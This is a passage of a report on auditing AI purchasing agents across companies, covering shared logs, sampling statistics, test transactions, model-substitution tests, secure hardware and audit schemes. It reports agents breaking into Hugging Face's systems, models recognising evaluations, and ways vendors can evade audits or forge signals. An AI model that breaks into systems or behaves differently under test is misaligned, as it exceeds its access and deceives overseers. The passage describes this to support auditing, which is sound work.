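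In the paper's main hypothetical example, an airline needs 300 rooms after a flight disruption and has a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED). Hotel A offers 120 rooms at AED 640 each, hotel B offers 100 at AED 580 and hotel C offers 80 at AED 650. Hotel A eventually agrees to AED 600. The three deals cost AED 72,000, 58,000 and 52,000, which leaves AED 18,000 of the budget.

The hotels compete, so each can read only its own exchange with the airline and may not see the others' prices or how many rooms the airline still needs. Only the airline can connect all three deals and explain why it paid different prices. An auditor working for hotel A could confirm that the airline accepted the offer of AED 600, but not that it treated the three hotels fairly.

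The shared record therefore gives the hotels no more than an ordinary signed log of their own messages would. This limit comes from the confidentiality rules, so it would hold with any technology. The shared record might still help inside the airline. For example, an auditor who arrives after the planning agent has shut down could read the three exchanges and a signed private record that connects them. But an airline with separate logs could keep the same connecting record, and the researchers did not measure whether their design makes the auditor's work faster or more complete.

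The example also shows how prices can reveal confidential information. If the airline offers hotel A AED 560 because hotel B has offered AED 580, hotel A learns something about the competition. Software that permits only approved fields cannot prevent this, because price is an approved field. The researchers demonstrated the problem with a room count. Both 20 and 21 looked valid, but the choice between them could reveal the answer to a secret yes-or-no question.

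The finding applies to competitors. The buyer, supplier and compliance service in the server purchase could agree to share one record of the offer, its revisions and the check, while the buyer kept its spending limit private. Eberhardt and Habiba did not study this kind of cooperation, though a shared record may be most useful for it.

### How far the proposals have been tested

None of these papers reports a deployment between independently run companies.

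| Proposal | What the researchers ran | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Talea, by Eberhardt and Habiba | A trial system with one operator, and a simplified model of two deals | The gateways and confidentiality controls, which they have specified but not built |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure, by Nguyen and Husain | A simulation of eight organisations in one program, with one shared log | Joining logs that separate organisations keep |
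| Evidence bundles, by Alshammari and Bahsi | A local prototype with 300 invented healthcare cases | Separate companies and truly independent witnesses |
| Conditions for auditability, by Nian and colleagues | Separate tests of three tools | A complete audit, or one that combines several companies' partial records |
| InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues | No benchmarks, which they leave for later papers | Whether the design works in practice |

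The model of two deals is a simplified system with a finite number of reachable situations, and a program checks whether any of them breaks a rule. It found no violations in three versions with between 448 and 576 situations. When Eberhardt and Habiba removed the budget check, overspending became possible. When they released the airline's money whenever a hotel's answer was late, some bookings were left without funds because the hotel might already have confirmed. The model supports the logic of these rules, but the gateways haven't been built, so it can't reveal errors in them.

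In Agent Trust Infrastructure, each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they need no central authority. The system also compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version. In the 11 attack scenarios that Nguyen and Husain tested at every stage, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The system stopped every attempt to swap the approved model for another, all of which succeeded without it.

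Those figures measure prevention, not how well an auditor could reconstruct a decision. The log was tested separately, but only briefly. It records allowed actions but not refused ones, so it would not include the blocked $16,000 order described above. The configuration check relies on reports from the computer that runs the agent, and someone who controls that computer could falsify them. The next section covers stronger proofs of which model produced an output.

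An evidence bundle contains the signed message and the proofs needed to check it later, even if the original systems are offline. Alshammari and Bahsi created 1,200 bundles for referrals, scans, results and insurance claims. In the main test, their software rejected all 17 deliberately damaged bundles. Checking a claim took about 0.9 seconds, though longer logs made checking slower. A claim with the result it relied on took up about 12 kilobytes. At that size, 5,000 orders a month would need about 60 megabytes, plus the shared log, so storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

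Creating the records also seems to take little time. Nian and colleagues report that a tool that checks each action and writes a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Another of their tools hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote what if the logs are missing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. This could help identify the author of a disputed message, but it can't restore a lost approval or show that an agent obeyed its limit. The researchers developed all of these tools themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing.

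### Keeping the records confidential

Companies are often least willing to share the records that would help an auditor most. A purchasing agent's full log may include its maximum price, rival offers and the names of employees who approved orders. The GDPR also requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect and to delete it when they no longer need it, which conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can alter.

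Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping sensitive data outside the log and recording only its hash. But a plain hash does not hide a value that somebody can guess. If the buyer's limit is a whole number of dollars up to $1 million, a competitor could hash every possibility in seconds and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the data before hashing it. It can later delete the data and the random number without changing the log. The remaining hash may still count as personal data if someone could connect it to a person.

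**Selective disclosure** means showing the auditor only the relevant entries. With a Merkle tree, the company can prove that one approval is in the log without revealing the others. Because the company might choose entries that make it look good, the auditor should pick them at random, using the total number of entries given in the checkpoint. A sample is not enough for some questions, such as whether all orders together stayed below a monthly limit. Nian and colleagues consider redaction and similar methods plausible but do not establish which of them would leave enough evidence for an audit.

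**A trusted holder of records** is a separate organisation that receives copies from every company. In the hotel example, it could compare all three deals without showing any hotel the others' prices. It could also preserve the evidence if one company closed or lost its files. But somebody would have to pay it, and holding the trade secrets of competing firms would make it a target for thieves. Encryption would reduce the risk of theft if the holder could open the records only with a second key kept by an arbitrator. The papers discussed here do not test this arrangement.

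**Access only after a dispute** exposes the least information. Each company keeps its own evidence, and a reviewer sees it only if the companies disagree, which is the use the evidence bundles are designed for. But the companies need a safeguard, such as exchanging signed hashes of their records during the deal, or either one could rewrite its records without detection once the dispute begins. This option also fails when the injured party doesn't know it has a complaint. A supplier that the compliance service wrongly rejected may never start a dispute, so nobody would open the records.

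For ordinary purchases, it seems reasonable for each company to keep its full records, sign every message it sends to the other company, and send regular checkpoints to a neutral party. The auditor could examine random entries under a duty of confidentiality, and the other company would see them only in a dispute. Having a trusted third party hold the records makes more sense when one firm deals with many competitors, or when the people harmed have no contract and no records of their own.

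## How can an auditor test whether the systems behave as the contract says?

An auditor can sample past decisions, send test transactions, check which model is running, verify individual computations, and run the companies' systems together. Sampling is the simplest of these tests. It can show that ordinary breaches are uncommon but not that a disaster is very rare, and it reveals little about a system that has changed since the sampled decisions were made. The more demanding tests fill some of these gaps, but they need more cooperation from the companies and their vendors.

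### Sampling past decisions

Suppose a contract allows at most 1 per cent of orders to breach its terms. An auditor picks orders at random from the buyer's records, checks each one and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is *r*, a random order is clean with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* orders are all clean with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r* once this probability is no more than 5 per cent:

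(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*).

For low breach rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *r*.

| Breach rate to rule out | Clean random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 |

The confidence level describes how often an auditor could reach the wrong conclusion by chance. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, at most one audit in twenty would find all 299 sampled orders clean.

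Even a compliant company's sample will often contain a breach. If the company's true breach rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, a random sample of 299 orders will include at least one breach 78 per cent of the time. To allow for one breach and still reach the same conclusion, an auditor needs 473 orders. The contract should fix the sample size and the permitted number of breaches in advance. Otherwise an auditor who finds a breach could keep drawing orders until the result looks acceptable.

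The calculation assumes that the list of orders is complete, which depends on the log checks in the previous section. It also assumes that the auditor is equally likely to pick any order and recognises every breach. An auditor who overlooks half the breaches would need to check 598 orders without finding a breach to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. The breaches don't have to be independent if the auditor picks individual orders from a fixed list. But picking whole days would be risky, because one outdated price list could cause a breach in every order that day.

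A shorter list of orders needs a smaller sample. If the buyer placed 1,000 orders in a quarter, a sample of 258 with no breaches is enough to conclude that fewer than ten of the 1,000 were breaches. This conclusion applies only to that quarter. Extending it to the next quarter assumes that the system and the kind of orders it handles stay the same.

Random sampling can also miss the orders that matter most. If 100 of a company's 5,000 monthly orders exceed $10,000, a random sample of 299 will include only about six of them. The auditor could check all 100 large orders and a random 299 of the others. This gives an exact breach rate for the month's large orders and a limit on the rate for the rest. The auditor must weight the two groups by their size, or the large orders will distort the overall rate. The same approach works for first orders from new suppliers and for orders with unusual terms.

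Even heavier sampling can't establish how often a disaster will happen. If an auditor checks 100 large orders and finds no breaches, the future breach rate for such orders could still be up to about 3 per cent. If each breach could cost $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $30,000 per order. A company that makes ten such purchases a year would need 15,000 years of cases without a breach to verify the limit of one error in 50,000 decisions from the section on escalation. Pooling them with routine orders would not help, because an agent's record of buying printer paper is poor evidence of how it handles a factory lease. The auditor also doesn't know which unusual feature will cause the next disaster, so can't be sure of sampling the right cases. It is more practical to test whether the software meant to block disastrous orders does so.

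### Sending test transactions

A test transaction is an order or request that the auditor creates to see how the systems respond. It can produce a situation that is rare in the records. In the server purchase, for example, the auditor could start a negotiation with a $20,000 limit, lower the limit to $10,000 halfway through, and see whether the agent still agrees to buy the servers for $16,000. If it does, that one test proves the fault, whereas a sample of past orders might not include a negotiation in which the limit changed.

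Tests are easier to interpret in pairs. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs each of its test tasks for coding agents twice, with one controlled difference, such as whether a temporary failure interrupts the work. An auditor could run the same negotiation with and without the change of limit. If the agent makes a mistake only when the limit changes, the change is the probable cause. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each pair several times.

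Tests between companies need the supplier's cooperation, because an unannounced test order could lead the supplier to reserve stock or turn away a real customer. A few named people at each firm can know about the test and cancel the order before it becomes binding. They should not tell the teams that run the agents.

The results apply only to the system the auditor tested, so the auditor should record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and repeat the most important tests whenever a firm gives notice of a change.

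A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars did this in the emissions scandal of 2015, which *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses as a warning for audits of AI. A company could program its software to recognise an auditor's account and send that account's orders to a person. The model might also respond differently without anyone intending it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research finding that language models can often recognise an evaluation.

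Invented tests are easy to recognise. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits. It recognised at least 99.6 per cent of other audits made from invented tasks, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary requests. When the researchers took their tasks from real software projects that other users were also working on, the classifier recognised at most 1.1 per cent of the audits, about what guessing would achieve. An auditor of purchasing agents could therefore copy real orders and change one detail, instead of inventing a supplier. The timing, account and payment details should look ordinary too.

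### Checking which model is running

A vendor can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it promised. It might use a smaller model, or a quantised version of the promised one, which stores its numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. The buyer usually sees only the answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical problem. For a given prompt *x*, the promised model produces each possible answer *y* with probability *P*<sub>promised</sub>(*y*|*x*), and the service produces it with probability *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*|*x*). The auditor tests whether the two distributions are equal. One answer proves little, because most models can answer the same question in several ways, so the auditor collects many answers from the service and compares them with many from a trusted copy of the promised model.

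Testing a model's outputs to detect a substitute works poorly when the substitute is similar to the original. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers were right between 49 and 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Earlier research had reported about 98 per cent accuracy for distinguishing different models. Standard exams didn't help much either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and its quantised version scored 77.8 per cent. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and the vendor can change that answer with one line of instructions.

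A vendor can make detection harder by substituting only some of the time. If it sends a share *s* of requests to the cheaper model, the distribution of answers becomes

*P*<sub>mixed</sub> = (1 − *s*)*P*<sub>promised</sub> + *sP*<sub>cheaper</sub>.

If a share *s* of the answers is substituted, the difference from the promised distribution is *s* times as large as under full substitution. At 20 per cent, the difference is a fifth as large, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a standard test for comparing distributions caught a 20 per cent substitution about 5 per cent of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate, so the test was useless at that level.

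The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence of which model is running than the words themselves. However, many vendors don't release these probabilities in full, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, which it can't get if the developer keeps the model private. The probabilities also vary slightly between computers and software versions, so a small difference doesn't prove that the vendor substituted another model.

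#### A hidden signal in the reasoning summary

Some services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning with the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this summary to identify the model. Before the service launches, a trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of about 30 per cent of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts how many words in a summary come from the promised model's list and compares the count with what is normal for that model.

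With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1 per cent, the method detected an average of 97.5 per cent of substitutions on general questions, 99.9 per cent in mathematics and all of them in programming. Its lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4 per cent. A text classifier without the hidden signal averaged 52 per cent on the general questions. The add-on had little effect on the quality of the models' answers.

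The method was less reliable for quantised versions of the same model. It detected most quantised versions of the three larger models, but its detection rate for one quantised version of the smallest was only 4 per cent in programming tasks. Rewriting the summaries reduced the average detection rate for mathematics to 79 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitute models to imitate the hidden signal, and in the worst case the auditor's test accepted 63 per cent of the forgeries. All four models in the main experiments were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

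The vendor has to install the add-on, so a buyer cannot use this method without the vendor's cooperation. The method also identifies the model that wrote the summary, which may not be the model that made the decision. A dishonest vendor could have a cheap model negotiate the purchase and then have the promised model summarize it.

#### When an honest change looks like fraud

A vendor may keep the same model but change how it runs, for example by switching off its longer reasoning, adding instructions or adjusting how randomly it chooses words. Lu and colleagues show that tests for model substitution often wrongly flag these changes as fraud, because the tests compare the service with the promised model in only one set-up.

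The researchers tested honest services that ran the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted set-ups. They wrongly accused a service in 68.6 per cent of audits when they compared it only with the default set-up, but in 1.4 per cent when they compared it with all nine. Collecting more evidence made the first method worse. Its average rate of false accusations rose from 24 to 37 per cent with four batches of tasks instead of one, for one group of measurements on the publicly available models. The test was detecting real differences, but they came from the permitted set-ups rather than from a new model.

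CertClaim includes the permitted set-ups in the vendor's promise. The auditor runs the promised model in each set-up *g* and calculates *p<sub>g</sub>*, which is low if an honest service using *g* would rarely produce evidence this unusual. The auditor rejects the vendor's claim only if every *p<sub>g</sub>* is 5 per cent or less. A single set-up has to explain all of the evidence, so a vendor can't use one to explain its agent's working habits and another to explain its answers to direct questions.

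Across 18 combinations of models, software and tasks, CertClaim detected an average of 97 per cent of substitutions at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It stayed within its promised limit on false accusations in every combination, whereas each of six earlier methods exceeded the limit in at least a third of the combinations where it could be applied. CertClaim was less effective against models made by blending the promised model with a closely related one, and when a vendor recognised the auditor's direct questions. If the vendor answered half of those questions with the promised model, the detection rate for one quantised substitute fell to 15 per cent.

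These results are for coding agents and come from the researchers' own tests of the method. Purchasing agents may leave weaker evidence, since a short negotiation contains less text than a programming task. The auditor also needs genuine samples from the promised model, taken from a public copy or supplied by its developer.

When few vendors cheat, even a good test will flag some honest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vendors run a substitute. A test that flags 97 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the honest vendors will flag about 58 vendors, of whom nine or ten are honest. If it flags 5 per cent of the honest vendors, almost half of those flagged will be honest. A positive result should therefore lead to a second audit with new tasks and a request for the vendor's records before anyone ends a contract.

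A buyer should also consider whether the model's set-up matters more to it than the model's identity. In tests by Lu and colleagues, some permitted changes, such as switching off reasoning, affected an agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a close derivative did. A contract that names the model but allows any set-up could therefore leave the buyer with a very different agent. The contract should list the permitted set-ups, which would also give the auditor something definite to compare the service with.

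### Verifying the computation itself

An auditor can use statistical tests to infer which model is running from its outputs. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs provide direct evidence about the computation, which makes it much harder for a vendor to cheat on only some requests.

#### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the same machine cannot read or alter. When a vendor loads a model into it, the hardware can produce a signed statement containing a hash of the program and the model. The auditor compares this hash with the approved version's hash. A quantised model would have a different hash, so the auditor can detect the substitution that text classifiers missed.

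Cai and colleagues measured the cost on one Nvidia H100 processor, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first word | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first word | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Output per second | 1 | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | 15% |
| Output per second | 64 | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | 3% |

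The last row is the most relevant to a busy vendor, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token (a word or part of a word). A 3 per cent loss seems acceptable for important decisions. Larger models need several processors working together, so the figures for them may differ. The method has no fixed limit on model size, because the hardware runs the model in the normal way. The main constraint is how much protected memory the vendor has.

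The auditor still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and know the hash of the approved version. The vendor must also agree to provide the signed statements. If the protected area contains only the model, the statements do not cover the harness, which could change a price after the model produces it. For a purchasing agent, it would be better to protect the harness as well.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

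A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The vendor converts the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, written as *C*. It then proves that it knows a secret *w*, such as the model's weights, for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* is the input and *y* is the result. A published hash ties *w* to the approved model. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the vendor's computer.

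Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system that organises such proofs for audits. In their example, a bank proves that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data. For a credit model with about 7,800 parameters, a proof took 0.74 seconds to create and 0.15 seconds to check. For five image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, each proof took just under eight seconds to create.

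Extrapolating from these times would be unwise. The largest image model required 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest but took almost the same time. The researchers attribute this to software that padded every model to the same size. They also ran each image model only once.

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for one run of a much larger language model, with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes. That might be acceptable for one disputed decision, but an agent may run its model many times in a single negotiation. The model they tested is also small compared with those that companies are likely to use for complex purchases.

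A vendor could save computation by proving only a random sample of its answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, that does this. The vendor links all of its answers in a hash chain, which it must fix before it learns which answers the auditor will choose. It then produces full proofs for the chosen answers. Valid proofs for 299 random answers would give the auditor 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the answers came from the wrong computation, by the calculation at the start of this section.

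The proof is usually about a rounded version of the model, because the method works with whole numbers. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the rounding can change results by up to about 0.1 per cent, which could matter for a score close to a cut-off. They also warn that a company could produce proofs with the approved model while using another for its customers. Secure hardware can help auditors detect this by showing which model the live service has loaded.

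#### A correct computation can still give a bad decision

Neither method shows that the decision was good. In the server purchase, the auditor could have perfect evidence that the approved model ran without interference, received a limit of $20,000 and accepted a price of $16,000. That evidence would show that the computation was correct, but not that the limit was out of date.

Checking the limit at the last minute, as described in the section on contracts, would have caught this, but not a wrong figure in the database itself. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the parties already accept the model but disagree about whether somebody replaced it. To settle a disagreement about the model's quality, they need test transactions and a sample of its past decisions.

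### Running the companies' systems together

Two agents can each pass their own tests and still fail when they interact, because each responds to what the other does. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the whole system needs testing.

Suppose a buyer's agent resends an order if it receives no answer within 60 seconds. The supplier's agent treats each message as a new order and sometimes takes 90 seconds to check its stock. Each agent passed its own company's tests, because the buyer tested with a simulated supplier that answered immediately and the supplier tested with customers who sent each order once. When the companies connect the agents and a stock check takes 90 seconds, the buyer's agent resends the order and the buyer receives two deliveries.

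Other failures develop over many transactions. For example, a buyer's agent may accept any repeat order priced no more than 5 per cent above the last one, while the supplier's agent raises its price by 4 per cent after each quick acceptance. Every order satisfies the buyer's rule, but after ten increases the price is 48 per cent higher. An auditor who tested one order, or even tested each agent with 1,000 unrelated orders, would miss this.

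A joint evaluation needs a shared test environment where such failures can do no harm. The companies should connect the versions of their systems that they actually use, including the harness, tools and standing instructions, because a simplified copy may not have the same time limits or permissions. The money, stock and customer data should be fictitious but realistic. The environment should be able to run months of transactions quickly and return to the same starting point, so the auditor can reproduce a failure.

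The auditor also needs to deliberately introduce problems, such as a lost message, a slow reply, a changed spending limit or a new version of one firm's model. Before the test, the companies should agree on what counts as a failure. Software could check the joint record against the machine-checkable conditions described in the section on contracts, and a person could judge the cases those conditions do not cover.

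Each company can run its agent on its own computers and connect through a gateway operated by the auditor, so the companies don't have to show each other their agents. The auditor sees the messages and outcomes, while each company sees only what it would see in a real transaction. But repeated tests can reveal secrets. A supplier that watched a buyer's agent refuse hundreds of prices could work out the most the buyer would pay. The test should therefore use invented price limits, and the auditor should keep the detailed results confidential.

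The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If three firms each have four permitted set-ups, there are 64 combinations. Running 299 clean tests in each would take 19,136 tests, and a single new set-up at one firm would add 4,784 more. The companies could test the most common combinations thoroughly and the others briefly, then repeat the important tests when one firm changes its system. An open marketplace where new agents arrive every day cannot test every pair, so it would have to rely more on limits that apply to any pair, such as a maximum order value.

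### How access limits the auditor's conclusions

A counterparty usually sees only the messages it sends and receives. An auditor with a test account can also choose the inputs, and one with access to records and settings can check whether an outcome was within the agent's authority. Deeper access might include the model's scores for each possible answer or the internal values it calculates while producing one. Companies resist giving this access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data.

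To measure how much each kind of access helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' access to a model, the number of answers they could examine, and their size. The results depended heavily on the question.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups on average. More answers and a larger auditing network reduced the estimate's error considerably. Seeing inside the model helped little, which makes sense because the task concerns the model's final answers. An auditor who wants to measure a contract's error rate should probably ask for more cases before access to the model's internals.

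Another task was to detect a company that answered the auditor's question dishonestly, by reporting the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only a yes or no, it had a 50 per cent chance of ranking a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, which is no better than guessing, however many answers it examined. With scores and all the internal values, the chance rose to about 69 per cent on average. In the server purchase, the compliance service returns only a pass or a fail. If it reported a pass that belonged to another supplier, the auditor would need other evidence to notice, such as the signed hash of the offer described in the previous section.

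The researchers also tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same measure, an auditor with 3,000 replies but no internal values scored 90 per cent, and one with 100 replies and one layer of internal values scored 92 per cent. With 3,000 replies and that layer, the score was 98 per cent. But a detector trained on one type of lie scored only 67 per cent on average on new types, even with full access. More training examples sometimes lowered this score, probably because the detector learned details specific to the lies it had seen. A good score on known tricks is therefore not evidence that an auditor would catch a new one.

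The first two experiments used small, artificial models, so the exact figures won't apply to a purchasing agent. They are useful because they show that companies can sometimes negotiate. A vendor that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer more test cases instead, which may be enough to measure an error rate but not to detect a false report.

Access also includes time and the freedom to choose questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the limits on an outside investigation of the incident by the research organisation METR. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not send questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Such an investigation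 can establish useful facts, but it cannot test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. An audit report should state any such limits next to its conclusions.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table applies these methods to terms that two companies might put in their contract.

| Contract claim | Suitable test | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2% of negotiated orders differ from the approved terms | A random sample of past orders, of which 149 must be clean for 95% confidence | The error rate after the system or the type of order changes |
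| Orders above $10,000 wait for approval | A check of every large order, plus test orders just above and below the limit | Whether the approver understood the order |
| The agent confirms its spending limit before each commitment | A test negotiation during which the limit changes | Whether the limit is right, and how the agent behaves in untested situations |
| The vendor runs the promised model | A comparison with that model in every permitted set-up | Whether the vendor uses a very similar model, or a substitute for only a few requests |
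| The approved model produced a particular answer | Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether the input was correct and the decision was sensible |
| The companies' agents keep to the contract when they deal with each other | A joint evaluation with delays, lost messages and repeated orders | How they behave with other counterparties or after an update |
| A disastrous order happens less than once in 50,000 decisions | No practical sample, so a test of the software that should block such orders | The actual rate of disasters |

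## Who audits these systems, and how independent are the auditors?

Accounting firms, certification bodies and research laboratories all audit AI systems, but no widely used scheme covers a decision chain run by several companies. Most schemes examine how one company manages its AI or how one system behaves. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Two companies can adapt existing methods to audit their own chain, but they have to decide for themselves how to appoint the auditor, what it can access and what it has the right to report.

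### What an audit can examine

An audit of a company's management process examines how the company runs its AI, such as whether the buyer in the server purchase makes someone responsible for each agent and investigates its mistakes. An audit of a single system examines what that system does, such as whether the purchasing agent stays within its spending limit. An audit of a chain examines what the companies' systems do together, including whether the buyer accepted the same offer that the compliance service checked.

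Passing one of these audits is weak evidence of passing the others. A well-managed company can own a faulty agent, and two agents that work well separately can fail when connected, like the pair in the previous section that turned one order into two deliveries.

### Reports on service providers

A company that outsources work can ask for an accountant's report on the provider's controls, the procedures meant to prevent and catch errors. The best-known report in the United States is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). An international standard, ISAE 3402, governs reports on controls that affect customers' financial statements. It would suit an outsourced agent that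 pays invoices, but probably not a service that screens suppliers.

SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the compliance service requires two employees to approve every change to its list of barred companies. A Type 1 report dated 30 June would show only that this rule existed and made sense on that day. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the accountant would also check a sample of the changes from those months for both approvals, which could reveal that staff had skipped the second approval in April.

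How the examination treats subcontractors matters just as much. If the compliance service rents its language model from a vendor, the accountant can use the inclusive method and test the vendor's controls too, provided the vendor cooperates. With the carve-out method, the report describes what the vendor does and which controls it should have, but the accountant does not test those controls. A buyer who reads that the accountant found no exceptions may not realise that the examination left out the model that makes the decisions.

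Collecting a report from every firm is not the same as auditing the chain. The reports may cover different months, and each one assumes that customers have certain controls of their own. The compliance service's report, for example, might assume that buyers resubmit an offer whenever it changes. If a buyer doesn't, the service can still have a clean report while the buyer accepts an unchecked offer, as in the earlier network card example.

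### Standards for AI management and AI agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, manage its relations with suppliers and customers, and correct problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate shows that the company has a working management process, but it doesn't show that any particular agent makes good decisions.

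A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification bodies. It adds requirements for AI expertise to a general standard that already bars these bodies from advising a company on the management system they certify. This reduces one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its certification body.

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. Its developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A certificate lasts a year, but the agent must undergo new technical tests every quarter to keep it. Quarterly tests suit agents better than a three-year cycle because companies often change the underlying models. However, each certificate covers only one agent and its provider, so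 a buyer and a supplier could both hold one and still disagree about what "delivery within 14 days" means.

Few schemes review both the company's process and the system's results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University that attempts both. It has a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group of stakeholders, a rubric for scoring the company's practices and the system's results, and a template for the final report. The stakeholders include end users and the people the system affects, whom many technical reviews ignore.

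The researchers tried the prototype on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report that it was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, since the researchers ran both trials themselves. The prototype examines one system at a time and is not designed to show that a better process causes better results. The responsibility chart would be the easiest part to extend to a chain of companies. For instance, listing all three firms in the server purchase might show that nobody is responsible for repeating the compliance check after an offer changes.

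### Auditing the contract itself

Accountants can already examine almost any subject under a general international standard called ISAE 3000, as long as the criteria are clear, complete and neutral enough to give consistent results. A contract with the precise terms described earlier could supply those criteria. The accountant can offer either reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, or limited assurance, which is based on less work.

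A cheaper option is an engagement with agreed procedures. The companies specify what the accountant will do, and the accountant reports the results without an overall conclusion. For example, they might ask the accountant to compare every order above $10,000 with the approval records, and the accountant could report that 97 of the 100 orders had a matching approval. The findings are hard to dispute, but the procedures miss any problem the companies didn't think to look for, and the report gives outsiders no assurance.

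| Scheme | Company's management process | Single system | Chain of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISAE 3402 report | Controls over one service | Only through those controls | Only the subcontractors that the accountant includes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | No | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Partly | Yes | No |
| Carnegie Mellon prototype | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engagement based on the contract | If the contract covers it | If the contract covers it | Yes, if every firm cooperates |

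### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool. The audit does not examine whether the tool picks good employees or treats people with disabilities fairly.

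For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish its reasoning. When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

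Employers may also have a financial reason not to publish. A poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if somebody notices the violation.

New York City rarely enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that its consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in two years. Relying on complaints was always likely to work badly, because candidates seldom know that a tool rejected them. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

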